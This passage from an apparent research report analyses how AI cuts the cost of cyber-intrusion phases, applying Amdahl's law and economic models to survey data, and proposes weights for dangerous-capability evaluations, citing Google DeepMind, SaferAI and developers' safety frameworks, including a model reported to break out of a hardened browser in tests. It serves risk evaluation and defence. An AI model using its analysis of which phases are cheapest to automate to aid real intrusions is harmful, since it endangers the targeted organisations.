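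Researchers can also give more weight to the kinds of case that are least likely to appear. If pᵢ is the chance that case i enters the dataset and sᵢ is a phase's cost share in that case, the corrected average is

Σ(sᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

Suppose there are 100 attacks with new exploits, in which weaponization accounts for 50% of the cost, and 100 phishing attacks, in which it accounts for 5%. Companies publish half of the exploit attacks and a tenth of the phishing attacks. Weaponization's average share is 42.5% across the 60 published cases, but correcting for the publication rates gives 27.5%, the true average across all 200 attacks.

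Hospital researchers use this method because a one-day survey of patients includes too many long stays. When Doerken, Zingg and colleagues (2019, in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*) applied it to 1,314 patients in Geneva, the estimated average stay fell from 47 days to 12. In *Application of an updated methodology to estimate the burden of healthcare-associated infections*, a similar correction cut the estimated burden of such infections in Italy by about half.

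The Geneva researchers knew how long each patient had stayed, but nobody knows how likely a phishing campaign is to get into a public report. An evaluator therefore has to try several values. In the example, guessing 20% instead of the true 10% gives a corrected average of 35%, and guessing 5% gives 20%. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing one figure from it.

Weighting cannot restore a kind of case that had no chance of appearing in the data. In the dwell-time example, counting each discovered 300-day intrusion about 5.5 times (355/65) brings the mean back to 155 days. But if some intrusions lasted 400 days, none that started during the year would be discovered by its end, so there would be no such cases to weight. Charniga and colleagues also advise against adjusting for truncation and for growth in the number of cases at the same time, because the result overestimates the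 delay.

A range of estimates can also be biased. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts give confidence intervals for each part of a model, and a computer draws thousands of random values from them to produce a range for the total risk. This handles disagreement and ordinary uncertainty well. But the baselines come partly from threat intelligence and past cases, so a bias shared by those sources would shift the whole range without widening it. The paper advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

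Rankings are often more reliable than exact shares, and an evaluator can calculate how large a bias would have to be to reverse one. In Google's survey, weaponization's mean share was 11 times that of installation and 1.9 times that of reconnaissance. It seems unlikely that selection exaggerated weaponization 11-fold relative to installation for attacks of that kind, but a 1.9-fold exaggeration relative to reconnaissance is easy to imagine. However, in the example of the 100 groups, leaving out the failures cut the ratio of weaponization to reconnaissance by a factor of nine, so correcting the survey for missing failures would probably widen weaponization's lead. The order of delivery and command and control is even less certain, since a 1.3-fold bias would reverse it.

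Better data would help more than any of these adjustments. Investigators could search a random sample of networks thoroughly, whether or not anything had raised an alarm. This sample would overrepresent long intrusions, but they could correct for that once they knew how long each had lasted. The search would still miss attackers who gave up before reaching a network, so researchers would have to look for them in attackers' own records and AI providers' logs.

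## What automating one phase saves across a whole intrusion

Suppose a controlled test shows that AI makes one phase ten times cheaper. The cost of the whole intrusion falls by a smaller factor, because the attackers still have to pay for the other six phases. Computer designers use Amdahl's law to calculate this kind of effect, and the same arithmetic works for intrusions.

### From computers to intrusions

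Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, argued against building computers out of many processors (Amdahl, 1967). He noted that data-management "housekeeping" made up 40% of the instructions computers executed and seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve this overhead but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. With the overhead halved, a computer would still need 20% of the original time even if extra processors did everything else instantly, so it could be at most five times as fast. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the original speed.

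His paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual formula:

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

Here s is the fraction of a single processor's time spent on work that must run in sequence, p is the rest, and N is the number of processors. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s, so a program that is 5% sequential can run at most 20 times as fast.

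In an intrusion, if phase i has cost share sᵢ and becomes kᵢ times cheaper, it now costs sᵢ/kᵢ of the original total. Adding up the phases gives

remaining cost = Σ sᵢ/kᵢ

When only one phase changes, the saving is sᵢ(1 − 1/kᵢ). The part in brackets is the reduction that a controlled test measures, so a 90% reduction means kᵢ is 10. The saving can't exceed sᵢ, the phase's cost share, however large kᵢ becomes.

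### How the bottleneck moves

The table applies the formula to the mean shares from Google's expert survey, rounded to whole numbers, when weaponization becomes ten times cheaper.

| Phase | Cost before | Cost after | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19 | 19 | 28% |
| Weaponization | 36 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Delivery | 8 | 8 | 12% |
| Exploitation | 10 | 10 | 15% |
| Installation | 3 | 3 | 4% |
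| Command and control | 6 | 6 | 9% |
| Actions on objectives | 18 | 18 | 27% |
| Total | 100 | 67.6 | 100% |

The total cost falls by about 32%. Weaponization drops below the 10% threshold for a bottleneck, delivery rises above it, and reconnaissance becomes the most expensive phase. The old cost shares still describe an attacker without AI, but they poorly predict how much the next improvement would save an attacker who has it.

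| Change from the original costs | Remaining cost | Intrusions for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization 10 times cheaper | 67.6 | 1.48 times as many |
| Weaponization 100 times cheaper | 64.4 | 1.55 times as many |
| Weaponization free | 64.0 | 1.56 times as many |
| Weaponization and reconnaissance 10 times cheaper | 50.5 | 1.98 times as many |
| Everything except actions on objectives 10 times cheaper | 26.2 | 3.8 times as many |
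| Every phase 10 times cheaper | 10.0 | 10 times as many |

Once the cost of weaponization has been cut tenfold, a second tenfold cut saves only about 3% of the intrusion's original cost, while a first tenfold cut to the cost of reconnaissance saves 17%.

The limit of 1.56 applies to an attack with average cost shares, which few real attacks have. Suppose weaponization accounts for 72% of the cost in half of all attacks and none in the other half. Its mean share is still 36%, but making it free would let attackers carry out 3.6 times as many attacks of the first kind and no more of the second.

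### Evidence from the wider economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to automation. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarizes work by the economist Charles Jones. Under Amdahl's law, making all software free would raise output by only about 2%.

The bottleneck has moved in the economy too. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes that a computer chip has 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share fell even though businesses use far more of it.

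They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with all the later improvements in machines for tasks that were already automated. By analogy, attackers would eventually gain more from using AI in additional phases of an intrusion than from using better AI in the same phase.

Jones and Tonetti's model is less rigid than Amdahl's formula, which assumes that attackers need the same amount of every phase whatever it costs. Economists measure flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when producers must use inputs in fixed proportions. In a model like theirs, the cost of an intrusion would be

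remaining cost = [Σ sᵢ(1/kᵢ)^(1 − σ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at zero, this is Amdahl's formula. With the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, making weaponization ten times cheaper saves 38%, compared with 32% under Amdahl's formula. Making it free saves 47%, which is more than its cost share, because attackers can do more weaponization and less of the other work. For instance, a group with plenty of exploits needs less reconnaissance to find a machine that one of them will work on. Nobody seems to have estimated σ for intrusions, so 47% is only an illustration, but the maximum saving is probably higher than Amdahl's formula implies.

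### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats an intrusion as a list of separate jobs that attackers do once each. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey that includes models of attack costs, similarly assumes that phases happen in order and that each must succeed before the next can start. Real attackers don't always follow this order. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls the kill chain idealized and notes that MITRE ATT&CK allows for attackers who skip stages or move back and forth between them.

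**Overlapping phases.** Overlap between phases changes how long an intrusion takes but not its labour cost, because a day's work costs the same whether or not somebody else is working on another phase. Suppose one person spends 30 days on reconnaissance while another spends 40 on weaponization, and the remaining phases then take one person 20 days. Making weaponization ten times faster saves 36 of the 90 days of labour, or 40%. The intrusion shortens from 60 days to 50, or 17%, because the remaining phases still can't start until the reconnaissance is finished.

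Cutting the cost of reusable work saves a smaller share of the total when the work is spread over more targets. For the group that buys a $200,000 exploit and spends $5,000 on each target, a tenfold cut in the exploit's price saves 88% on a single attack and 26% on a campaign against 100 targets, while a group that already owns the exploit saves nothing.

When half of all weaponization attempts fail, weaponization accounts for about 53% of the total cost, so making it ten times cheaper saves 48% of the total instead of 32%.

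Preventing failures can also save more than a phase's share of the cost. Suppose each attempt costs 100, half of all attempts fail during actions on objectives, and each failure forces the attackers to start over. A success then costs 200 on average. If AI prevents those failures without making any phase cheaper, the cost falls to 100, a saving of 50% from a phase with an 18% share. Reliability is valuable late in an intrusion because a failure there means repeating all the earlier phases.

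Early in 2026, models still could not complete long attacks reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to models issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of an operation and failing to recover from simple errors. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was finishing the hardest British test network in every run, though no defenders were responding.

Reliability also makes the savings from neighbouring phases depend on each other. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps in which a person may need to check the AI's output. When AI does several steps in a row, the person can check only the last result. Suppose each check takes two hours, AI succeeds at each of two phases with probability q, and its running cost is negligible. The expected human time is

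- 4/q hours with a check after each phase
- 2/q² hours with one check at the end, if a failure means repeating both phases

Checking each phase and checking once at the end take the same time when q is 50%. At 90%, a single check at the end is faster, taking about 2.5 hours instead of 4.4. At 40%, it is slower, taking 12.5 hours instead of 10. A small improvement near such a threshold can therefore change how attackers organize the work, and adding up the savings from separate tests would miss that benefit. Demirer and colleagues found that people tend to use AI for blocks of consecutive steps in ordinary business processes, but their evidence doesn't cover criminals.

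**Switching routes.** Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the cost of each phase. Suppose an intrusion costs 100 with an exploit but 80 with a stolen password, so attackers use the password. If AI cuts the exploit route to 67.6, they switch and save 12.4, or about 16%. An analyst who used the cost shares of the exploit route would predict a saving of 32%. An analyst who used only recent intrusions, all of them with stolen passwords, would give weaponization a share of zero and predict no saving.

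Attackers have to complete every essential phase on the route they choose, but they can choose among several routes. Two familiar claims about hacking can therefore both be true. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the arguments that the defence has an advantage, and "attackers only need one success" among the arguments that the offence does.

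### Attackers who lack a skill

The calculations so far assume an attacker who could finish the intrusion without AI. That assumption fails for a group that can't write an exploit, buy one or find a way to do without it. AI that supplies the missing skill could take that group from no attacks to many, even if the phase is a small share of the cost for other attackers. In the formula, the missing phase is infinitely expensive for this group, so its share s is effectively 100% and Amdahl's limit of 1/(1 − s) becomes infinite.

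Automating one phase could greatly increase the number of attacks. In a hypothetical case, 50 groups can carry out every phase and can each afford ten intrusions a year, while another 400 lack only the ability to develop exploits. If AI only makes weaponization ten times cheaper for the first 50, the total rises from 500 intrusions a year to 740. If it also makes the other 400 as capable as the first 50, and they have similar budgets, the total rises to 6,660.

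This objection is right, so the cost-share limit applies only to attackers who are already able to finish. The objection's importance depends on how many attackers lack just one skill. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests that many lack more. Multiplying the experts' two medians for a team of ten hackers gives a 0.05% chance of both developing the exploit and carrying out the rest of a worm attack. Being given the exploit would raise the team's chance of finishing a hundredfold, to 5%. With the forecasters' medians, the chance would rise from 12.5% to 50%. Multiplying medians is crude, but under either set of estimates, at least half of such teams would still be unable to finish.

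The cost calculation still applies to attackers who could have hired somebody or bought access to a network. The objection is strongest for attackers with no money or criminal contacts. Murphy and Stone expect more such attackers because AI can coach a beginner through setting up servers, studying a target and using Metasploit, a widely available hacking toolkit. In late 2026, Britain's cyber agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but this only weakly supports their prediction because the agency thought the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities.

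### Gustafson's reply and the number of attacks

Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories, had results that seemed to contradict Amdahl. On a machine with 1,024 processors, three programs did 1,016 to 1,021 times as much work as a single processor could do in the same time. Their sequential parts took 0.4–0.8% of the time, which would seem to limit the speedup to between 110 and 200.

Gustafson explained that people rarely use a more powerful computer to solve the same problem faster. They solve a bigger problem in the same time, such as a more detailed simulation, and most of the extra work is of the kind that many processors can share. He therefore held the time constant instead of the problem:

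scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

Here s′ and p′ are the sequential and parallel fractions of the time on the machine with many processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Amdahl's formula instead uses the fractions of the time on one processor. A program that spends 0.4% of its time on sequential work with 1,024 processors would spend only 0.0004% on it with one, because the parallel work would take much longer. With that figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 1,020. The two formulas are therefore consistent, and Gustafson's objection was to the assumption that the amount of work stays the same.

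Attackers can also use the savings to attack more targets. The group with the $200,000 exploit spends $700,000 to attack 100 targets. If AI makes the work on each target ten times cheaper, the same campaign costs $250,000, or 2.8 times less. But if the group keeps spending $700,000, it can attack 1,000 targets. Making the exploit ten times cheaper instead would let it attack only 136. AI that reduces the cost per target can therefore increase the number of victims far more than the saving on a fixed campaign suggests.

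Attackers' budgets may also grow, because a criminal who expects to make a profit can find more money. The limit of 1.56 times as many intrusions therefore holds only for a fixed budget. Murphy and Stone start from the rule that attackers leave a company alone when another dollar spent on attacking it would bring in less than a dollar. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 and would yield at least that much at 100 companies, and the number of such companies quadruples each time the required yield halves. If the cost falls by 32%, about 219 companies are worth attacking, and total spending on attacks rises by 48%.

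Murphy and Stone think the risk of arrest also deters attackers, and that AI reduces this risk. Investigators often identify hackers by their reused malware, working hours and habits. These clues may be less revealing when AI writes the code and works around the clock.

Attackers can also use the time AI saves to do the remaining work better. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes this for ordinary jobs in which a worker has a fixed amount of time and the quality of each task affects the value of the others. An intruder who no longer has to write exploits might spend the extra weeks hiding more carefully. More attempts would then succeed at the same cost per attempt, so measuring only that cost would miss the benefit.

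A modest saving for attackers can also lead to a large loss for everyone else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. One of his examples is a malicious user hacking the financial system with AI.

### Whether defenders become the next constraint

Cheaper attempts help attackers less if more of those attempts fail. Defenders can cancel a 32% fall in the cost of an attempt by reducing its chance of success by 32%, for instance from 50% to 34%.

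Some organizations can probably do this. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database software before the code was released. They also cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's work on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. When investment is low, extra spending tends to favour attackers, because defenders are unlikely to have found the flaws that attackers find. When it is high, defenders may find nearly all of them.

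Most companies are much closer to the first case. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Even a large company that reacts quickly can leave a system unpatched. Equifax, an American credit agency, began patching a critical flaw soon after it was announced on March 6, 2017, and thought it had finished within days. But it had missed one old web application. Attackers began exploiting the application on May 13, and Equifax didn't notice until July 30. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems.

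A moderate rise in attacks could also overwhelm a security team that had been keeping up. Suppose a team can investigate 100 incidents a month and receives 80. If cheaper weaponization increases attacks by 48%, the team receives 118, and its backlog grows by 18 a month. Intruders would then have more time to work before anyone investigated, which would raise their chance of success.

There is little evidence from AI-assisted attacks apart from the 2025 espionage campaign, in which most targets kept the intruders out. Murphy and Stone base their argument on surveys and older breaches, not on measurements of how companies cope with a rising number of AI-assisted attacks. But they note that companies with weak security tend to increase their spending sharply only after an attack succeeds. If that pattern continues, better defences will limit attackers at many companies only after a first wave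 of cheaper attacks has succeeded.

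## Turning cost shares into evaluation choices and weights

Once evaluators have estimated cost shares, they still have to choose which abilities to test and how much each result should count. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a four-part procedure that ends in a single score for each AI model, but did not calculate the score.

### Google DeepMind's four-part procedure

| Part | What they proposed | What they did |
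|---|---|---|
| Choose representative attacks | A "basket" of attack types that changes as attackers do | Chose seven types |
| Find bottlenecks | Use investigators' data and expert estimates to find the phases that hinder attackers most | Listed bottlenecks for six types and surveyed experts about thirteen past attacks |
| Build tests for the bottlenecks | Realistic networks with noisy data and defences, and measures of time, success, required skill and scalability | Picked 50 existing challenges from an outside company and measured success rates |
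| Combine the savings | A "cost differential score" for each model | Published success rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings, but no score |

The missing type in the second row is cross-site scripting, which is also absent from the chart. The bottleneck lists are only loosely connected to the cost shares. For example, one bottleneck listed for denial of service is generating enough traffic to overwhelm the target, but the cost shares come from thirteen famous incidents, none of which was a denial-of-service attack. An evaluator therefore can't take weights for that type from the survey.

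Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for the cost differential score. One that fits their description is

score = Σ fₐ (Σ sₐᵢ rₐᵢ)

Here fₐ is the importance of attack type a, sₐᵢ is the cost share of phase i in that type, and rₐᵢ is the reduction in that phase's cost that a test measures. The part in brackets is the saving on one attack. If a basket contains two equally important attacks, and a model saves 30% of the cost of one and 10% of the cost of the other, its score is 20%. The published success rates are not enough to calculate rₐᵢ.

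Google has continued to use part of the method. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety report on a later model, the company's cyber risk work focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Experts estimated what each part of several attacks cost and whether foreseeable advances in AI could substantially reduce those costs. This extends the bottleneck analysis with forecasts rather than a score calculated from test results.

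### Deciding whether to test an ability

A phase with a low cost share deserves little weight in the score, but it is still worth testing. Suppose a model does six phases perfectly and always fails at installation, which has a mean share of 3% in Google's survey. Its weighted score is 97%, yet it can't complete an intrusion by itself. The 97% is a reasonable measure of how much the model helps an attacker who can do the installation. To find out whether the model can attack alone, an evaluator needs a pass or fail on every phase the attack depends on, or a test of the complete attack.

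Evaluators should also test an ability when they don't know how much its phase of the attack costs. Command and control is a good candidate, because its cost can't be determined from dwell times or short tests. If its share of the total cost could be anything from 2% to 30%, leaving out the test amounts to assuming the share is near 2%.

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend more testing of evasion and of persistence, the ability to keep access to a system. They chose these abilities because AI showed promise in them and other evaluators had largely neglected them. Those are sensible reasons to run the tests, but they do not justify a large weight in a score that measures savings, because both abilities matter mainly in installation and in command and control, which have small cost shares.

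An evaluator can reasonably skip a test when even the highest plausible cost share is tiny, such as 2%, and attackers can already do the work without AI.

### Four weighting rules

The formulas below give the weight of phase i before the evaluator scales all the weights to add up to 100%.

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cost share | sᵢ |
| Expected saving | sᵢ × eᵢ, where eᵢ is the reduction in cost that the evaluator expects from AI |
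| Prevalence | nᵢ / N, where nᵢ of N real attacks used the ability |
| Expected harm | H(AI helps with phase i) − H(no AI), where H is the expected harm from attacks |

Cost share is the right weight for combining reductions that an evaluator has already measured, because multiplying each phase's share sᵢ by its reduction rᵢ and adding the results gives the total saving. When the evaluator is still deciding what to test, ranking phases by cost share can put them in the wrong order. If AI can cut the cost of a phase with a 40% share by only 10%, the saving is 4% of the total, whereas a possible 90% reduction in a phase with a 10% share would save 9%. Cost shares are also misleading when attackers have a cheaper way around the expensive phase.

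Multiplying each share by the expected reduction corrects the order in that example, so this rule is better for choosing tests. But it is a bad way to weight the results, because it counts the reduction twice, first as a forecast in the weight and then as the measured result. Suppose the evaluator expected a 10% reduction in the larger phase and a new model achieves 80%. The real saving there is now 32%, compared with 9% in the smaller phase. With weights based on the old forecast, the larger phase scores 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and the smaller one 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, so the evaluator would wrongly rank the smaller phase first.

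Weighting by prevalence gives too much weight to common tasks that cost almost nothing and too little to methods that are rare because they are expensive, which are the ones AI might make common. If only 2% of attacks use a method because it takes months of expert work, its weight will be 2% even if a model can now do the work in a day. Prevalence is more useful for setting fₐ, the importance of each type of attack, but an evaluator worried about severe harm also has to consider how much damage each type does, since the most common attacks may do little.

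Expected harm is closest to what most evaluators care about, but it relies on the most guesswork. It will rank phases in the wrong order whenever the errors in the estimates are larger than the differences between phases. The separate effects also can't be added together. If AI doubles either the number of attempts or their chance of success, harm rises by 100%, but if it doubles both, harm rises by 300%.

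### Comparing two models

Suppose that model A makes weaponization ten times cheaper and changes nothing else, while model B halves the cost of the other six phases and leaves weaponization as it was. If weaponization's cost share is s, the savings are

A: 0.9s

B: 0.5(1 − s)

| Attack profile | Weaponization's share | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical ransomware group that buys access | 10% | 9% | 45% |
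| Mean in Google's survey | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| The same mean without SolarWinds | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| WannaCry, if the attackers had developed the exploit | 75% | 68% | 13% |

The models save the same amount when s is 35.7%. The survey's mean happens to be 35.94%, so close to that point that dropping one unusual attack from the sample gives A a clear lead. For the ransomware group, B saves five times as much as A, and no plausible error in the shares would put A ahead.

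Giving all seven phases the same weight would hide this difference between attackers. The average reduction across the phases would be 13% for A and 43% for B, whichever profile the evaluator chose.

The table covers only attackers who could finish the intrusion without AI. If a group lacks only the ability to write an exploit, an evaluator should separately report the capability the group gains from model A.

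### SaferAI's estimates of harm

In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI published an alternative that estimates harm directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine risk models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

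Cheaper attacks affect this result mainly through the first two factors. For example, if a tenfold fall in the cost of weaponization lets the same attackers make 48% more attempts, expected harm also rises by 48%, all else equal.

SaferAI splits an attack's chance of success into one probability for each "tactic", the broad categories in MITRE ATT&CK, and multiplies them together. A tactic's importance then depends on how often it fails, not on what it costs. Raising one tactic's chance of success from 90% to 100% increases expected harm by 11%, while raising another's from 10% to 20% doubles it.

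Nobody has data that directly connect a model's test scores to these factors, so SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the connection, and nine took part. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests. Each expert could make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a range and a confidence level. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

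Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so for the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large, so SaferAI thinks the simulated results may be too low.

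In seven of the nine scenarios, the models gave higher expected harm with the best AI of the time than without AI. The largest rise was in amateur phishing. This result needs caution, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people.

### Which tactics gained most

SaferAI divided the improvement in an attack's chance of success among its tactics in proportion to the logarithm of each tactic's gain. Suppose AI doubles the chance of getting into a network and multiplies the chance of running malicious code there by 1.2. The logarithms of 2 and 1.2 are 0.69 and 0.18, so getting in accounts for 79% of the improvement and running the code for 21%. Logarithms turn the multiplication of gains into addition, so the shares add up to 100%.

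In SaferAI's summary, the three tactics with the most uplift are execution (running malicious code), impact (disrupting or damaging systems and data) and initial access. The detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation (gaining more powerful permissions). The pattern varied widely between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of initial access fell.

This ranking is compatible with Google's survey, even though the survey looks very different, with reconnaissance and weaponization taking the largest shares. In some of SaferAI's models, reconnaissance and tool preparation always succeed, because an attack that fails there never starts. Any help from AI with that work then appears as more attempts or a better chance of success in later phases. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use SaferAI's ranking as a reason to give reconnaissance a low weight.

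In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models showed less harm with AI than without it. SaferAI gives two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, and they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the mean of a distribution as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

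If the baseline estimate ranges from 1 to 100 attackers, with 10 most likely, the mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert also thinks 10 is most likely with AI, but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean is 10. The expected number of attackers falls by 57% even though the best guess hasn't changed. So at least part of the apparent fall in harm is probably an artefact of the method.

SaferAI warns against relying on its exact numbers but considers the results useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. The example above shows that comparisons can be wrong too. The models also leave out any new defences that companies adopt in response to AI.

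### Bottlenecks in developers' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that define when a model's hacking ability requires stronger safeguards. The table summarises thresholds in force in January 2026, as collected in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). All six companies belong to the forum, which is an industry body.

| Company | Threshold | Main measure |
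|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Bottlenecks |
| Google DeepMind | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm |
| Anthropic | It significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Capability |
| Amazon | It enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | User's skill |
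| Microsoft ("High") | It gives people with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | User's skill |
| Meta | It can, for example, break into a well-protected corporate network automatically | Outcome |

Only OpenAI's threshold mentions bottlenecks, and it doesn't define them by cost share. OpenAI gives two examples of removing them, either of which is enough to meet the threshold: automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Model A from the earlier comparison could fit the second example if it did its work automatically. Model B might fit neither, although it saves the ransomware group five times as much. OpenAI could still decide that B removes a bottleneck, since the list of examples is not complete.

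OpenAI considers cost more explicitly in its rules for choosing which dangers to track. One condition is that attackers could not already achieve the outcome at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

OpenAI's decision on its model Astra shows how a threshold can put almost all the weight on one part of an attack. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High". It reported a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent ones, and the model found and used two zero-days while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra built exploit chains that broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Nearly all the published evidence concerns finding and exploiting flaws,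 which is enough because a model has to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions for "Critical". OpenAI noted that Astra used far fewer tokens than its predecessor, but it did not compare Astra's cost with the cost of human experts.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps its earlier wording about expected harm and measures the added harm against a baseline without generative AI. Its cost estimates can help show whether a model has reached the threshold, but someone still has to judge how much extra harm a given cost saving would cause.

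The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose a task costs $100 without AI, $20 with last year's model and $10 with a new one. The new model reduces the cost by 90% compared with no AI, but by only 50% compared with what attackers already had. The 90% figure is the right one for measuring AI's total effect, while the 50% figure is more relevant to whether releasing the new model would make much difference.

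The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking for the obstacles that hinder attackers most and running "bottleneck assessments" of five abilities:

- planning an attack
- discovering new zero-day exploits
- developing complex malware
- gaining wider access inside a network
- attacking a hardened target without human help

It assigns no weights to these abilities, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows exactly which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. This fits the high cost of weaponization in Google's survey, but the forum's reason is that finding new flaws is a jump in ability beyond exploiting known ones.

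Most of the frameworks focus on how AI helps less skilled attackers and generally don't set thresholds for its effect on highly skilled, well-funded groups. Weights taken from SolarWinds or Stuxnet would therefore fit many of these thresholds poorly.

OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so its wording about bottlenecks may change. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to keep using and developing the *Preparedness Framework*.

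### A procedure for setting weights

Evaluators can use cost shares without pretending to know them exactly:

1. Make a separate profile for each kind of attacker and each main way into a network. Use the same baseline, such as attackers without AI, for all of them.
2. Estimate each phase's cost share as a range, and note any skill or access that the attacker can't do without.
3. Test every ability that the attack depends on, every ability whose cost is unknown, and any other that could plausibly save more than a chosen limit, such as 5% of the total.
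4. Measure the reduction in cost, including failed attempts and human supervision, and weight it by cost share.
5. Recalculate the results across the ranges, and rank models or abilities only where the order holds.
6. Give the weights an expiry date.

Suppose an evaluator estimates that weaponization accounts for 5–15% of attack cost for ransomware groups and 25–50% for spies who develop their own exploits. For ransomware groups, model B saves more than model A across the whole range (43–48% against 5–14%). For spies, B leads by 38% to 23% at the low end of the range, and A leads by 45% to 25% at the high end. The evaluator should report that the order for spies is unknown, and that it switches from B to A when weaponization's share passes about 36%. Averaging the two profiles would put one model first, but the result would depend on an assumption about how much each kind of attacker matters.

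With more than two uncertain phases, the evaluator can have a computer draw thousands of possible sets of shares, each adding up to 100%, and count how often the order changes. SaferAI draws all the values in a set from the same expert. This is worth copying because someone who thinks exploits are easy to write may also think malware is easy to hide, and mixing different experts' answers would lose that connection.

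The expiry date should depend on what the evaluator is estimating. Expected reductions go out of date fastest. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the security tasks that models can complete would grow 5.9-fold in a year. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, but a yearly review would be too slow for expected reductions. Evaluators should revise these whenever a much stronger model appears.

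Baseline cost shares can stay in use longer because they describe attackers without AI. A year is a reasonable limit, with an earlier review if defenders close off a common way in or investigators find attackers using a new one.

Tests also need replacing as models improve. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* reports that models are close to the maximum score on many established hacking benchmarks. If every new model scores 100% on exploit writing, a 36% weight on that test adds 36 points to each model's score and no longer helps to tell them apart. The evaluator should then keep the weight but use a harder test. Irregular's replacement uses real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences, without planted flaws or hints about where to look.
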